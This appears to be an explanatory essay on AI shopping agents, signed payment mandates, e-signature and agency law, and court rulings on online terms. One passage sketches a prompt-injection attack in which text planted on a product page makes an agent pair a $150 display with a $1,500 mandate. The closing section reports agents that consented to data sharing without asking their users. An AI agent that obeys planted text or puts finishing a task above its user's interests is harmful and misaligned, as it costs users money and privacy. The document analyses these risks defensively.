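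Lioy and colleagues compare what two people see, but the verifier of a mandate is normally a program that applies constraints without displaying anything. The user therefore needs the words on the screen to mean the same as the rule the program will enforce. If the screen said "about two weeks" and the data set an expiry 30 days away, the mandate would fail that requirement, even if every later reader's screen also said "about two weeks".

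Bohm and colleagues described the basic attack in 2000. A smart card can keep its private key very safe, but it has no screen, so its owner must trust the shop's terminal. A rigged terminal could display one transaction and get a correctly working card to authorize another, perhaps a much larger payment or even a new mortgage on the owner's home.

Something similar happened to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025. Several people had to approve any transfer from the wallet. Attackers altered the web interface that the signers used, so it displayed a routine transfer but sent different data to be signed. Signing that data gave the attackers control of the wallet. All of the signatures were valid, and the attackers didn't need to break the algorithm or steal the signers' keys. Requiring several signatures is a good defense against one dishonest or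 careless signer, but it helps much less when the same interface misleads all of them.

The EU's 1999 directive on electronic signatures required that a secure signing device not alter the data or prevent it from being shown to the signer before signing. The eIDAS Regulation replaced the directive and keeps this rule for qualified devices in its Annex II. It also requires that the signer be able, with a high level of confidence, to keep the key under their sole control. The rule on showing the data is fairly weak because it doesn't require the device to show anything. Bohm and colleagues noticed another gap in the 1999 version. According to its preamble, the requirements for the device did not cover the whole system around it, so a compliant card could still sign a document that an infected computer had never displayed. The Bybit attackers exploited this kind of gap, in the software between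 the signers and their keys.

EU payment rules are stricter but cover less. For most remote payments, the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee, and the payer's approval produces a code that works only for those two. If malware changes either one afterward, the code fails. Payment companies must also protect the integrity of what the payer sees. This "dynamic linking" would work well for a $160 pair of boots that the user approves at the checkout. But the code covers only the amount and the payee, so it wouldn't show that the boots let in water. And a user who signs an open mandate on the 5th approves only a maximum price, so there is no exact amount to link until the agent fills a cart.

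### The rabbit in AP2's example

AP2 appears to adopt the principle, since its glossary describes the trusted surface as an interface that renders the mandate's content to the user. But in its example of an agent's request to a wallet, for the purchase of a pet rabbit, the text to display and the mandates to sign are separate objects.

| | Object for the screen | Object for signing |
|---|---|---|
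| Purpose | Defines the confirmation screen | Holds the checkout and payment mandates |
| Seller | Generic Merchant | Generic Merchant |
| Amount | "USD 150.00" | 15000, in cents |
| Item | One "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit" | No readable description, only the merchant's signed cart in encoded form and its digest |

The seller and the amount agree in this example. But the agent supplies both objects, and neither AP2's authorization model nor the core text's verification rules include an instruction for the wallet to compare them. A wallet that showed a misleading screen would violate the general statement that the user sees the mandate's content, but a developer who followed the example would have to think of the comparison independently. This design fails the standard of Lioy and colleagues at the outset, because the screen and the signing component receive different data.

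This matters because agents may not be trustworthy. AP2's security page assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text planted in material that an agent reads changes what the agent does. Such text on a product page might make the agent send a screen object for a $150 rabbit along with a mandate for $1,500 payable to a different shop. The security page lists attacks such as stealing a signed mandate, altering a payment in transit and spending the same mandate twice, but it doesn't list a screen that differs from the mandate.

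The merchant's signature on the cart is only a partial defense because it doesn't protect the text the agent writes separately for the screen. The agent can pair an accurate description of one cart with a different, genuinely signed cart.

The wallet could close most of this gap with ordinary code. It could check that 15000 cents equals $150.00 and that the sellers match, then decode the merchant's cart and look for the rabbit. More simply, it could discard the agent's text and build the screen from the mandates and the cart. AP2's other arrangement, in which the agent's provider runs the trusted surface, is better in this respect because the agent passes the mandate content to the surface, which displays it without a separate object for the screen. But one company then controls the agent, the screen and the signing key.

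The separate text might at least be useful later. AP2 builds on a standard called OpenID4VP, which lets a person approve and sign additional information when they present a digital credential. The example places both objects in the part of the request meant for such information, and names a method of calculating digests for each. So the signed response may well include a digest of the screen text. If someone kept the text itself, an investigator could then show exactly what the agent had sent for display. (This still would not prove that the wallet displayed it.)

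However, AP2's dispute procedure doesn't require the screen text. The investigator verifies the mandates, recomputes the cart's digest and matches the receipts to the mandates. Once these checks pass, the mandates can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". This is reasonable for the merchant and the payment companies, since their software received the mandates and signed receipts for them. But the user saw a screen, which none of the checks cover. If the user says the screen showed a rabbit for $150, a valid signature on a mandate for $1,500 can't settle the dispute, because the signature would be the same whichever amount the screen had shown.

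## What do e-signature and electronic-agent laws require of the human?

American law requires very little for a valid electronic signature. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines one as a sound, symbol or process, connected to a record, that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". The definition in the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is almost identical. Neither definition mentions cryptography. Under UETA's official comments, a name typed in an email, a click on "I agree" or a voice on an answering machine can count as a signature if the person meant to sign.

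So a mandate can involve two signatures, the cryptographic one and the one a lawyer would look for. The second is probably the user's press of "Approve", because that is the process the user adopts to sign. When the agent's provider signs with its own key, only the press belongs to the user. A user may even sign without seeing a trusted surface. If someone tells an agent "yes, go ahead and buy them", meaning to commit themselves, and the provider stores the recording with the order, those words could well be an electronic signature.

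A cryptographic signature can also fail to be a legal one. The comments to UETA note that a person may use a private key solely for access, with no intention to sign. This describes the user who touches the sensor thinking it only unlocks the phone. The same problem arose with fax machines. Towle's *E-Signatures*, a 2001 guide to the American rules, describes a New York case in which the court did not accept the sender's name at the top of a faxed guaranty as a signature, because fax machines print such a heading whether or not anyone means to sign.

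The person must also have intended to sign the specific record that bears their signature. In the rabbit example, a user who could prove that the screen showed $150 could argue that they never intended to sign a mandate for $1,500.

However, intending to sign takes much less than understanding the terms. According to UETA's comments, the signer must intend "to do a legally significant act". Someone who presses "Approve purchase" without scrolling down meets this standard because they know they are committing to something. Neither definition requires them to have noticed the 30 days or the missing word "waterproof".

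Under the general rule in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, a signature or contract can't be denied legal effect solely because it is electronic. It can still be invalid for any reason that would invalidate one on paper. Under UETA, the effect of a signature depends on the context and surrounding circumstances, so a court can consider what was on the screen.

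Under UETA, a record is also unenforceable against a recipient if the sender prevents them from storing or printing it. So an agent's provider would have trouble enforcing terms that it sent to a user but blocked the user from saving. But the rule wouldn't entitle the user to a copy of the provider's own files, such as its log of how the agent turned "about $150" into $220.

### Agreement as others see it

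Courts in common-law countries, such as England, the United States and Singapore, mostly follow the objective theory of contract. They ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the parties' words and actions, not what either party privately thought. Jonathan Mance, a judge in the Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), concluded that this theory had prevailed over some scholars' view that contracts rest on a real meeting of minds, and he quoted Australia's highest court to the same effect.

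The theory is hard on people who sign without reading. Anyone who receives a signed document will naturally assume that the signer accepts its contents. Common-law courts therefore generally hold signers to terms they never read, unless someone obtained the signature by fraud or misrepresentation. Lawyers call this the duty to read, although nobody can sue a person for failing to read. The unread terms simply apply. (With online terms, much depends on whether the site gave fair notice of them.)

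An exception applies when one party knows that the other has misunderstood the terms. Mance gives the example of a buyer who believes that a contract promises old oats, when its words allow the seller to deliver new ones. If the seller has learned of this belief, perhaps by reading a paper on the buyer's desk, the seller can't insist on delivering new oats. But the majority in the same case cited an English ruling that a contract stands if the mistake is about a background fact rather than a term, even when the other side knows about it.

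The shop that sold the canvas shoes probably didn't know of any mistake. Its software received an order for ordinary shoes at an ordinary price from an agent with a valid mandate. The user's sentence about waterproof boots went only to the agent. If the agent had asked the shop's chatbot for waterproof boots and then ordered the canvas shoes, the user would have a better argument, because the shop's records would show what the buyer thought the contract promised.

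### What signing does for the signer

Laws often require a signature partly to protect the signer. Towle quotes a Dutch study that lists nine functions of a signature. Some concern evidence and others concern caution, and a signed mandate serves some of these functions better than others.

| Function of a signature | How well a signed mandate performs it |
|---|---|
| Showing that nobody has altered the document | Better than ink, since any change makes the check fail |
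| Identifying the signer | Well if the key is on the user's own device, less well if the provider signs |
| Declaring that the signer accepts a legal commitment | Depends on what the screen said above the sensor |
| Protecting the signer against undue haste | Poorly if approval feels like unlocking the phone |
| Indicating that the signer knows the contents | Only by implication, as with ink |

Cryptography improves the evidence but does not make the signer pause. Signing a lease in ink is unusual enough that most people realize something serious is happening, whereas many people touch a sensor dozens of times a day. People also sign delivery forms without thinking, but signing in ink is hard to confuse with unlocking a phone.

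Several consumer-protection laws required customers to sign specific terms so that they would see each term and realize that somebody was drawing their attention to it. Kaner saw that the draft of UETA allowed an electronic signature to satisfy such a law without preserving that purpose. Kaner wanted the official comments to include advice that courts listen sympathetically when consumers argued that an electronic signature had given them less notice than ink would have. Kaner thought courts should be able to find a term unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, on that basis.

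The final act protects how a term is displayed more than how it is signed. If another law requires a warning in the equivalent of 20-point bold type, the warning must appear that way on a screen too. But an electronic signature satisfies any law that requires a signature, and the test is still whether the person intended to sign. If a state required a separate signature for any mandate that lasts more than a week, a wallet could probably comply by requiring a second touch of the same sensor, and the user might not realize why.

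### When a program makes the contract

In the boots example, the user signed on the 5th, but the agent made the contract with the shop on the 18th. Both American statutes would call the shopping agent an "electronic agent", a program that someone uses to initiate actions or respond to records without an individual reviewing them. The term covers far more than AI. UETA's comments include as examples a bookseller's website that takes orders and a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier.

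E-SIGN's definition adds that the program must act without an individual's review "at the time of the action or response". The agent can therefore still count as an electronic agent on the 18th, even though the user gave approval on the 5th. If the user had approved the final cart, only the shop's side of the sale would have been automated.

Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". States have enacted this rule, including Massachusetts, where the General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* uses the same words. A user therefore can't argue that there was no sale because they were asleep when the agent bought the shoes.

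A contract still needs somebody's intention, and the comment to section 14 states that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". This is convincing for the carmaker, which decides when its computer should order parts and then runs it. With a shopping agent, the provider did the programming, by training or configuring the model, and the user typed a sentence about boots. Neither chose $220. The comment doesn't explain how to combine the provider's and user's intentions when they differ, or what to do when neither had any intention about the point in dispute.

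In its comments on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws described an electronic agent as a tool without a will of its own, and said that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. But the commissioners thought that AI might produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" within the useful life of the act, and they left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. This was sensible in 1999, but it means that the act has no special rule for an agent that interprets vague requests.

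Under E-SIGN, in the text that Justia publishes, a contract can't be denied effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The provision doesn't set out when an action meets this condition. UETA's comments treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own, such as when an owner programs a computer to order goods once stocks reach certain levels. A merchant must therefore show that the shopping agent was this user's tool. A mandate with the agent's public key and the user's signature is excellent evidence of that, even if it contains nothing about waterproofing.

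UETA lets individuals undo some of their own mistakes. Someone who orders 1,000 widgets from a website when they meant to order 100 can cancel the order if the site gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. The seller can't exclude this right by contract.

But a confirmation screen is enough to remove the special protection, leaving only the ordinary law of mistake. Kaner noticed that the draft required only an opportunity to catch the error, not a reasonable opportunity, and the final wording is the same. So a screen that technically displays the quantity may protect the seller better than the buyer.

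The rule doesn't help the buyer of the canvas shoes, even if the shoes are unworn. It covers mistakes a person makes when dealing with the other party's machine, and here the buyer's own agent made the mistake.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine*, nobody on either side knew that the contracts were being made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market-maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others can trade. B2C2, another market-maker, used software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software calculated prices from other orders on the exchange. If there were too few orders, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. Boonen had lowered the fallback from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

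The events unfolded over a week:

1. On April 13, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make a related change to its own trading program. The program lost its access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether.
2. Existing orders gradually ran out. By April 19 there were very few left.
3. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.
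4. The best available price was now B2C2's fallback. Thirteen trades moved about 3,092 bitcoin to B2C2 in return for about 309 ether.
5. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and cancelled them, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's main defense was that the two customers had made a mistake and B2C2 could not take advantage of it. The Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this by four votes to one. Both sides' programs had run exactly as programmed, and the majority held that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades.

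The majority then reasoned that if the mistake did count, Quoine would have to show that B2C2 knew or should have known of it. But a trading program doesn't know anything, and nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened. So the court examined the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. It asked whether, when he set the fallback price, he knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. Anything he or B2C2 learned later, up to the moment of contract, would also count.

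On the trial judge's findings, the answer to both questions was no. Boonen had set the fallback mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" the next morning, after the contracts were made.

The court limited this approach to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. With such a program, investigators can trace the result back to a human decision. The software offered ether at 10 bitcoin because Boonen had typed in that number. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for any AI system that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

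Language models usually aren't deterministic in practice. If a user asks twice for boots at "about $150", the agent may write a ceiling of $165 the first time and $220 the second, and no programmer will have chosen either number. But in the canvas shoes example, the user is the one claiming a mistake, so the relevant knowledge would be the shop's. An ordinary checkout is deterministic, so a court could apply *Quoine* to it fairly easily, and would find nothing suspicious about a $210 price.

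The test works much less well if the shop sells through a chatbot. The chatbot's log might show that the agent confused canvas with waterproof leather and that the chatbot completed the sale anyway. No human at the shop would have known about the confusion or planned to exploit it. If a court looked only for human knowledge, the shop could do better with a chatbot than with an honest salesperson.

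Mance dissented. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. Boonen's email showed that he had seen this, and B2C2 could return the bitcoin without harming itself or anyone else, so Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. The majority objected that the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm without reserving a right to review the results, and that a court shouldn't add that right for them.

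Mance's approach seems better for language models because it doesn't depend on finding a programmer who made the decision. But it only helps with glaring errors. Anyone would have noticed the mistake if the canvas shoes had cost $52,500, which is 250 times their price, while a sale at $210 looks like thousands of others. A mandate with a price ceiling already blocks most of the errors that this part of the law handles best, but it doesn't stop plausible ones.

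### The United Nations model law

The UN's commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. According to the guide published with the text (UNCITRAL, 2025), it covers both deterministic systems and systems whose output is unpredictable. It also covers parties who use a system that another company operates and over which they have little control, a case that earlier UN texts were not written for. A shopper who uses a commercial AI agent is in this position.

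Article 7 sets rules for attributing an automated action to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, it applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person doesn't need to know what the system did at each step, and nobody has to determine what they were thinking.

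The user is very likely to be that person for the canvas shoes, because the user wanted footwear and the user's card was charged, although the provider controlled many of the settings and may have earned a fee. But this kind of attribution only identifies the person behind the machine, and article 7 leaves the legal consequences to other rules. UNCITRAL's working group also considered a rule for determining a person's state of mind from the system's design and how the person put it into operation, but decided to leave that question to judges.

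Article 8 is optional for countries that adopt the model law. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- The person behind the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

In the canvas shoes example, the user would have a decent argument on the first condition, since few people who ask for waterproof boots expect canvas. The shop could reply that someone who signs a mandate for "footwear" should expect any kind of footwear. The user would almost certainly lose on the second condition, because the shop had no indication that the user wanted boots.

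Article 8 might have changed the result in *Quoine*, where the price was so strange that B2C2 arguably should have known. But the article applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise, and filled orders were irreversible under Quoine's terms. A shop could try a similar term against consumers, but the term would have to comply with consumer-protection law, which the model law doesn't override.

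### Who answers for the canvas shoes?

UETA and UNCITRAL both start from the principle that whoever uses an agent must accept the results. This is reasonable because the user chose the agent and gains from its work, while the shop can't examine how it makes decisions. Shops would also be reluctant to sell to agents if customers could disown any purchase they disliked. By this principle, the user owes the shop $210.

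The rule's main weakness is that it suits businesses better than shoppers. UNCITRAL's guide describes a party that uses an automated system in "trade-related activities" and bears the risk of its output. A carmaker can test its ordering software for months and adjust the settings, but a shopper can only word the request carefully and read the mandate. Making the shopper pay for errors also gives the provider little reason to improve the agent's drafting, unless the shopper can recover the money from the provider.

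Under ordinary agency law, which governs people who act for others, a human assistant told to buy waterproof boots has no actual authority to buy canvas shoes. The employer may still owe the shop the money under the doctrine of apparent authority, if the employer's own conduct led the shop to believe that the assistant had permission. Signing a mandate for footwear up to $220 is conduct of this kind. UETA's drafters described a power of attorney as a formal type of agency agreement, and an open mandate looks much like a short power of attorney. So the shop can probably collect its $210 here too.

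The outcome is less certain if the shop never received a mandate, as with most of the web-form orders that Forter counted. The shop would then have to rely on something else the user did, such as giving the agent access to a stored card. Mance raised a similar doubt in *Quoine*. Most of the bitcoin that the exchange's software sold for one customer was not in that customer's account, and he questioned whether the exchange had even apparent authority to sell it.

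Agency law also gives the employer a claim against an assistant who ignores instructions. A similar claim would appeal to the shopper, but software has no money and no legal personality, so the shopper would have to claim against the provider. The provider may answer that it supplied a tool and never agreed to act as anyone's agent. The UN model law isn't intended to displace agency law, but it treats automated systems as tools, so it gives the shopper no direct way around this answer.

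A tort claim, which seeks compensation for a wrong such as negligence, would not affect the sale and would depend on whether the provider was careless. Omitting "waterproof" and turning "about $150" into $220 looks careless to a human reader. But courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, the provider's terms may limit its liability, and few people will sue over $210. UNCITRAL's guide expressly leaves claims against the company behind the system to other law.

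A user who sued the provider on either theory would need to prove what they had asked for, and a mandate the agent wrote is poor evidence of that.

Another option is to write new rules for agent purchases instead of extending old ones. UNCITRAL encourages parties to agree in advance how they will deal with unexpected actions. Shops and agent providers could agree that a user may cancel any order an agent places within 24 hours, without giving a reason. The user would see "canvas" in the order confirmation and cancel, without having to prove what anyone had intended. This would work well for boots, but it would be expensive for some sellers and useless for tickets to a concert that same evening.

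The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes terms that companies could put into their own contracts. The institute had not approved the May 2026 draft, and even approved terms would apply only to companies that chose to use them. A shopper whose agent buys the wrong shoes would need similar terms from the shop or the payment network, or a statute that gives the same protection.

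## What have courts made of clicks by people who did not read?

Someone who signs a paper contract without reading it is usually bound by its terms, because the law looks at outward conduct. On a website, people may not realize there is a contract to read, so American courts apply a two-part test to online terms. The site must give reasonably conspicuous notice that a particular act will count as accepting the terms, and the user must then perform that act. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, LLC*, a federal appeals ruling under California law, Murphy (2026) explains that online terms can bind a user who never opened them.

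Most of these cases concern arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court and often rule out class actions. A customer sues, the company cites the clause, and a judge studies a screenshot to decide whether the customer agreed to it. With shopping agents, the same dispute could arise over the screen where a user approves a mandate, or over the shop's checkout, where the agent may accept the shop's terms.

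### Clickwrap, browsewrap and sign-in wrap

Courts sort online terms by what the user does to accept them:

- With clickwrap, the user presses "I agree" or ticks a box after the site presents the terms. Courts generally enforce these.
- With browsewrap, the site links to its terms somewhere and treats anyone who uses the site as having accepted them. Courts often refuse to enforce these, because many users never learn that the terms exist.
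- With sign-in wrap, the user presses a button with another purpose, such as "Register", beside a notice that pressing it means accepting the terms. These are the hard cases.

In practice, these categories overlap. Florida law recognizes only clickwrap and browsewrap, and in *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (Kidd, 2026), a federal appeals court applying that law treated a subscription page as browsewrap. Goldman, in *11th Circuit Rejects TOS Formation*, points out that the court then closely followed a precedent about sign-in wrap. He wants courts to stop using these categories altogether.

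### What was on the screens

The details of the page usually matter more than the label. These screens come from seven cases, including two screens from *Hoover v. Cleo AI*.

| Case | What the user pressed | How the terms appeared | Did they bind the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Specht v. Netscape* (2002) | A download button | Notice of license terms below the button | No |
| *Meyer v. Uber* (2017) | "REGISTER" | Small notice with a blue link, lower on an uncluttered screen | Yes |
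| *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022) | "This is correct, Continue!" | Tiny gray notice above the button, with a link that was underlined but not colored | No |
| *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), first screen | "Continue", to sign up by email | Notice farther down, under a separate Facebook button | No |
| *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage* (2026) | "Calculate", then "Calculate your FREE results" | Small notice directly below each button, with a blue link | Yes |
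| *Tejon v. Zeus Networks* (2026) | One of two large red buttons | Small gray link below the buttons | No |
| *Hoover v. Cleo AI* (2026), 2019 screen | "Continue" | Blue links, but no explanation of which act meant agreeing | No |
| *Hoover v. Cleo AI* (2026), 2025 screens | "I agree" | Full terms in a scrolling box, with a line about arbitration above the button | Yes |

Small print alone doesn't decide these cases. Uber's notice was small too, but the screen had little else on it and the link stood out in blue. The page in *Berman* offered gift cards and free samples, and its images drew attention away from the notice. The *Berman* notice mentioned mandatory arbitration, which Uber's did not. But it began "I understand and agree" with no explanation that pressing "Continue" counted as agreeing.

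In *Chabolla*, a divided court found fault with the order of the page. Someone signing up by email would reach "Continue" first and have no reason to look below the Facebook button.

### Three decisions from 2026

Michael Dahdah visited LowerMyBills, a website that refers people to mortgage lenders, three times. He later sued Rocket Mortgage, an affiliated lender, over at least eight unwanted calls in four days, some as early as 5 a.m. The website's terms required arbitration of claims against its affiliates. Murphy draws four questions from earlier cases: whether the page was cluttered, how close the notice was to the button, whether the notice's size or color drew attention, and whether a user would expect an ongoing relationship with the company.

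LowerMyBills did well enough on all four, although the court called the overall question close. Its notice was directly below the button, and users saw a version of it twice. The court also thought that people seeking a mortgage referral would expect further contact and some conditions. It contrasted them with an earlier court's example of someone buying socks, who would not expect any terms beyond the sale. Someone buying boots probably wouldn't expect them either.

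Courts have also decided the same question against shops. Proskauer, a law firm that tracks online contract cases, describes a 2025 ruling in favor of a customer who bought clothes through guest checkout. The notice was below the "Place Order" button, much as in cases that companies had won, but a guest was less likely to expect a continuing relationship. A user whose agent checks out as a guest at an unfamiliar shop could make a similar argument.

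Roger Tejon subscribed to a video service and later sued it for allegedly sharing his viewing history. Kidd emphasizes the small gray link, the bright red buttons above it and the lack of any mention of arbitration. The dissenting judge saw the same page as a simple layout, with a light gray, underlined link on a black background, right beside the buttons every subscriber had to use. According to Proskauer, the page said that people agreed to the terms "by subscribing", but the majority thought the design didn't make this clear.

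Both readings of the screenshot are plausible, which is a weakness of a test based on what a "reasonably prudent Internet user" would have noticed. Under California law, a judge decides that question without a jury if nobody disputes how the page looked. District judges in Michigan had disagreed about LowerMyBills before the appeal. An experiment with a few hundred ordinary users would be better evidence of what people notice than a judge's impression of a screenshot.

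In *Hoover v. Cleo AI, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania considered three customers of a cash-advance app who had all used its 2019 screen. Its notice listed what followed from "agreeing to Cleo's TOS" (terms of service) but never explained how a customer would agree. Pressing "Continue" on that screen therefore did not bind them to the terms, and the one customer who had seen no other screen could continue the case in court.

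The other two customers had kept using the app and pressed "I agree" in 2025, about two years after the lawsuit began. The new terms covered past disputes, and neither customer had opted out by email within the 60 days allowed, so the court put their claims on hold for arbitration. It found no evidence that Cleo had misled them, since Cleo showed the same screens to all users who had not yet accepted the current terms. The two customers presumably didn't intend to give up their place in a lawsuit by opening an app, but the test didn't require that intent.

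Neither half of this ruling is entirely secure. Cleo has appealed the half that kept one customer in court (Cleo AI, *Notice of Appeal*, 2026). For the other half, the court assumed that a stricter Pennsylvania test was no longer good law, but a state appeals court has since adopted that test again, according to Montgomery McCracken's *The Chilutti Test Returns* (2026). That test requires the registration screen to state explicitly that the user is giving up a jury trial. The line above Cleo's "I agree" button mentioned arbitration and class actions, but not juries.

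If courts applied the usual test to a mandate screen, the screen could pass without showing every term. Suppose it reads "Shoes, up to $220", with a blue "details" link and a clear line above the button: "By pressing Approve, you accept all the terms of this mandate." This would probably be enough to bind a user to the 30-day term behind the link, even if they never opened it. The test is whether people had notice that terms existed, which they can have without knowing any of the terms.

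### A scam victim and a customer called "Testq Testing"

In December 2024, a fraudulent message on Steve Beckett's computer told him to call technical support. According to Orrick's *District court orders arbitration in cryptocurrency ATM scam dispute* (2026), the supposed support staff instructed him to put money into cryptocurrency ATMs, which he did in three transactions. He lost $7,000, according to Law360's *BECKETT v. BITCOIN DEPOT, INC. et al*, and sued the machines' operator. A federal judge in Indiana sent the case to arbitration in February 2026 because Beckett had accepted the operator's terms each time he used a machine.

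Proskauer describes these as clickwrap terms on a kiosk. Beckett was at the kiosk only because of the scam, so his clicks are very poor evidence of what he would have chosen freely. The court still found them enough for assent. But it decided only where his claims would be heard, not whether the operator owed him anything, and the operator was not the one who had lied to him.

A record of a click is much weaker evidence if the customer denies clicking. TCPAWorld's *NO FORM, NO FORUM* (2026) covers another dispute over calls from Rocket Mortgage. The company's records showed that somebody had asked about a $250,000 loan and pressed "Confirm & continue" below a notice about arbitration. The records had the right phone number for the plaintiff, a Mr. Dobronski, but gave the customer's name as "Testq Testing". However well the screen was designed, Rocket can't get arbitration unless it proves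 that Dobronski filled in the form.

### Should terms bind people who never read them?

The rule has good practical reasons behind it. A company can record a click but cannot tell whether the customer read the terms. If not reading were an excuse, customers could accept a deal and then back out if it went badly. People who read the terms would also be worse off, since only they would be bound by them.

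Certainty also matters because companies design their pages around earlier decisions. Murphy worried that rejecting LowerMyBills' page, when courts had accepted similar ones, would cause great uncertainty. The rule still protects customers from hidden terms, since a company must give them a fair opportunity to read the terms.

Boyack, in *Modern Consumer Contracting and Online Terms*, argues that this opportunity is worth little because people do not bother to find and read online terms. Making the terms longer costs a company nothing. Customers who do not read them do not notice when they become harsher, so customers' choices put no pressure on companies to keep them fair. Boyack objects to courts treating terms that one side wrote and controls as if both sides had chosen them.

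This seems right about opt-outs in particular. Cleo gave customers 60 days to opt out, but that helped only those who had read far enough into the terms to find the offer.

An experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how people look at web pages. It used mock websites that each contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users. Each of the 22 participants completed eight of the 16 tasks alone, so only about 11 people attempted each one. When a page disguised relevant information, 20% found it and took it into account. A third changed a harmful preselected setting, and 45% handled a confusingly worded checkbox correctly. Several participants said they scanned pages quickly for anything that "jumps out".

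These pages were deliberately deceptive, so people would probably do better with an honest notice. But people who scan only for what stands out are likely to miss an arbitration clause on page 12.

Boyack's argument shows that a ruling for the company is weak evidence that the person who clicked understood the terms. The company has proved assent by showing that a notice was visible and that somebody pressed a button, but it has not proved informed intent, which the law doesn't require. The argument doesn't show that courts should release everyone from contracts they didn't read, because the practical reasons for enforcing them would remain.

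### When somebody else does the clicking

Sandra Maggi had never bought a plane ticket, so a friend, Kathy Martin, bought tickets to Italy for her and her husband. Martin spent an hour on the phone with a travel agency while completing its online forms, and pressed a button to accept terms that included an arbitration clause. After a dispute over a refund, Maggi argued that she had never seen those terms and had given Martin permission only to buy tickets and what they both thought was insurance.

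Maggi lost in *Maggi v. International Travel Network, LLC*. Bibas (2026) finds that Martin had actual authority because she reasonably believed that Maggi wanted her to accept whatever the purchase required. Martin also had apparent authority because Maggi was there for much of the call and the agency's representative could hear Maggi giving directions.

The user of an AI agent could easily face the same argument. But Maggi was usually in the room and could have asked Martin what she was agreeing to. In the boots example, nobody could have shown the user the terms of the sale on the 5th, because the agent had not yet chosen among the three shops, and on the 18th the user was elsewhere.

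FBT Gibbons, a law firm, asks whether the legally effective acceptance of a shop's terms is the user's earlier instruction or the agent's later click. Neither is satisfactory alone, because the user had no notice of the terms when giving the instruction, and only the agent, a program, received notice before the click.

*Maggi* suggests combining them, so that the instruction gives the agent authority and the click accepts the terms. Courts will probably take this approach to ordinary conditions of sale, since otherwise few shops could rely on any terms when selling to agents. It is less convincing for terms that change what the user is buying. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys a replacement product whose terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. A user who asked for one replacement can reasonably deny having authorized the subscription.

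FBT Gibbons also thinks that users of agents may have a better chance of showing that a term is unconscionable. Courts usually reject this argument online because the customer could have read the terms before clicking. That reasoning is weaker if the customer never visited the page.

### What is conspicuous to a program?

The four questions in *Dahdah* are about human eyesight and attention, and they may give odd results when an agent views the page. Tang and colleagues explain that some agents work from screenshots and may fix on a bright button and miss a faint link, while others read the page's underlying code, mostly in the order it was written. For an agent that reads code, tiny gray text is as legible as a red button.

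A company could therefore argue that its page gave an AI agent very good notice of the terms, even if the same page would not have given a human enough. The AI agent could read the full terms in seconds, and under ordinary agency law, what a human agent learns on the job usually counts as known to the employer. If courts extended this rule to software, a subscriber like Tejon who sent an AI agent to sign up might lose because the agent would have found the gray link, and the company would say that the subscriber knew about it too.

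This would be harsh on someone whose agent never mentioned the terms. Courts could avoid that result by asking what the person had a fair chance to see, or by treating the software as a tool that has no knowledge to pass on. None of the rulings discussed here had to decide this question, because a person clicked in every case.

### An agent that agreed to advertising

Even when an agent finds the text on a page, it may not act on it sensibly. Before their test with people, Tang and colleagues ran six agents through the same 16 tasks. Four were general language models connected to software that controls a browser, and two were commercial computer-use products, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use.

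In one task, the researchers told an agent running on GPT-4o to subscribe to a content creator. The page had a confusing checkbox about personalized advertising. The agent concluded that it had to consent to subscribe, so it agreed to share the user's data without asking. Two of the other general models also failed, and one avoided the trap. Both commercial agents stopped to ask the user.

When a site had ticked a data-sharing box in advance, two of the models mentioned it in their reasoning but did not untick it. One reasoned that the box was already checked, so there was no need to interact with it. The researchers attribute this to agents putting finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. All six models are now old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. The pauses are more informative, because they came from a safety policy that a provider can build into any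 agent.

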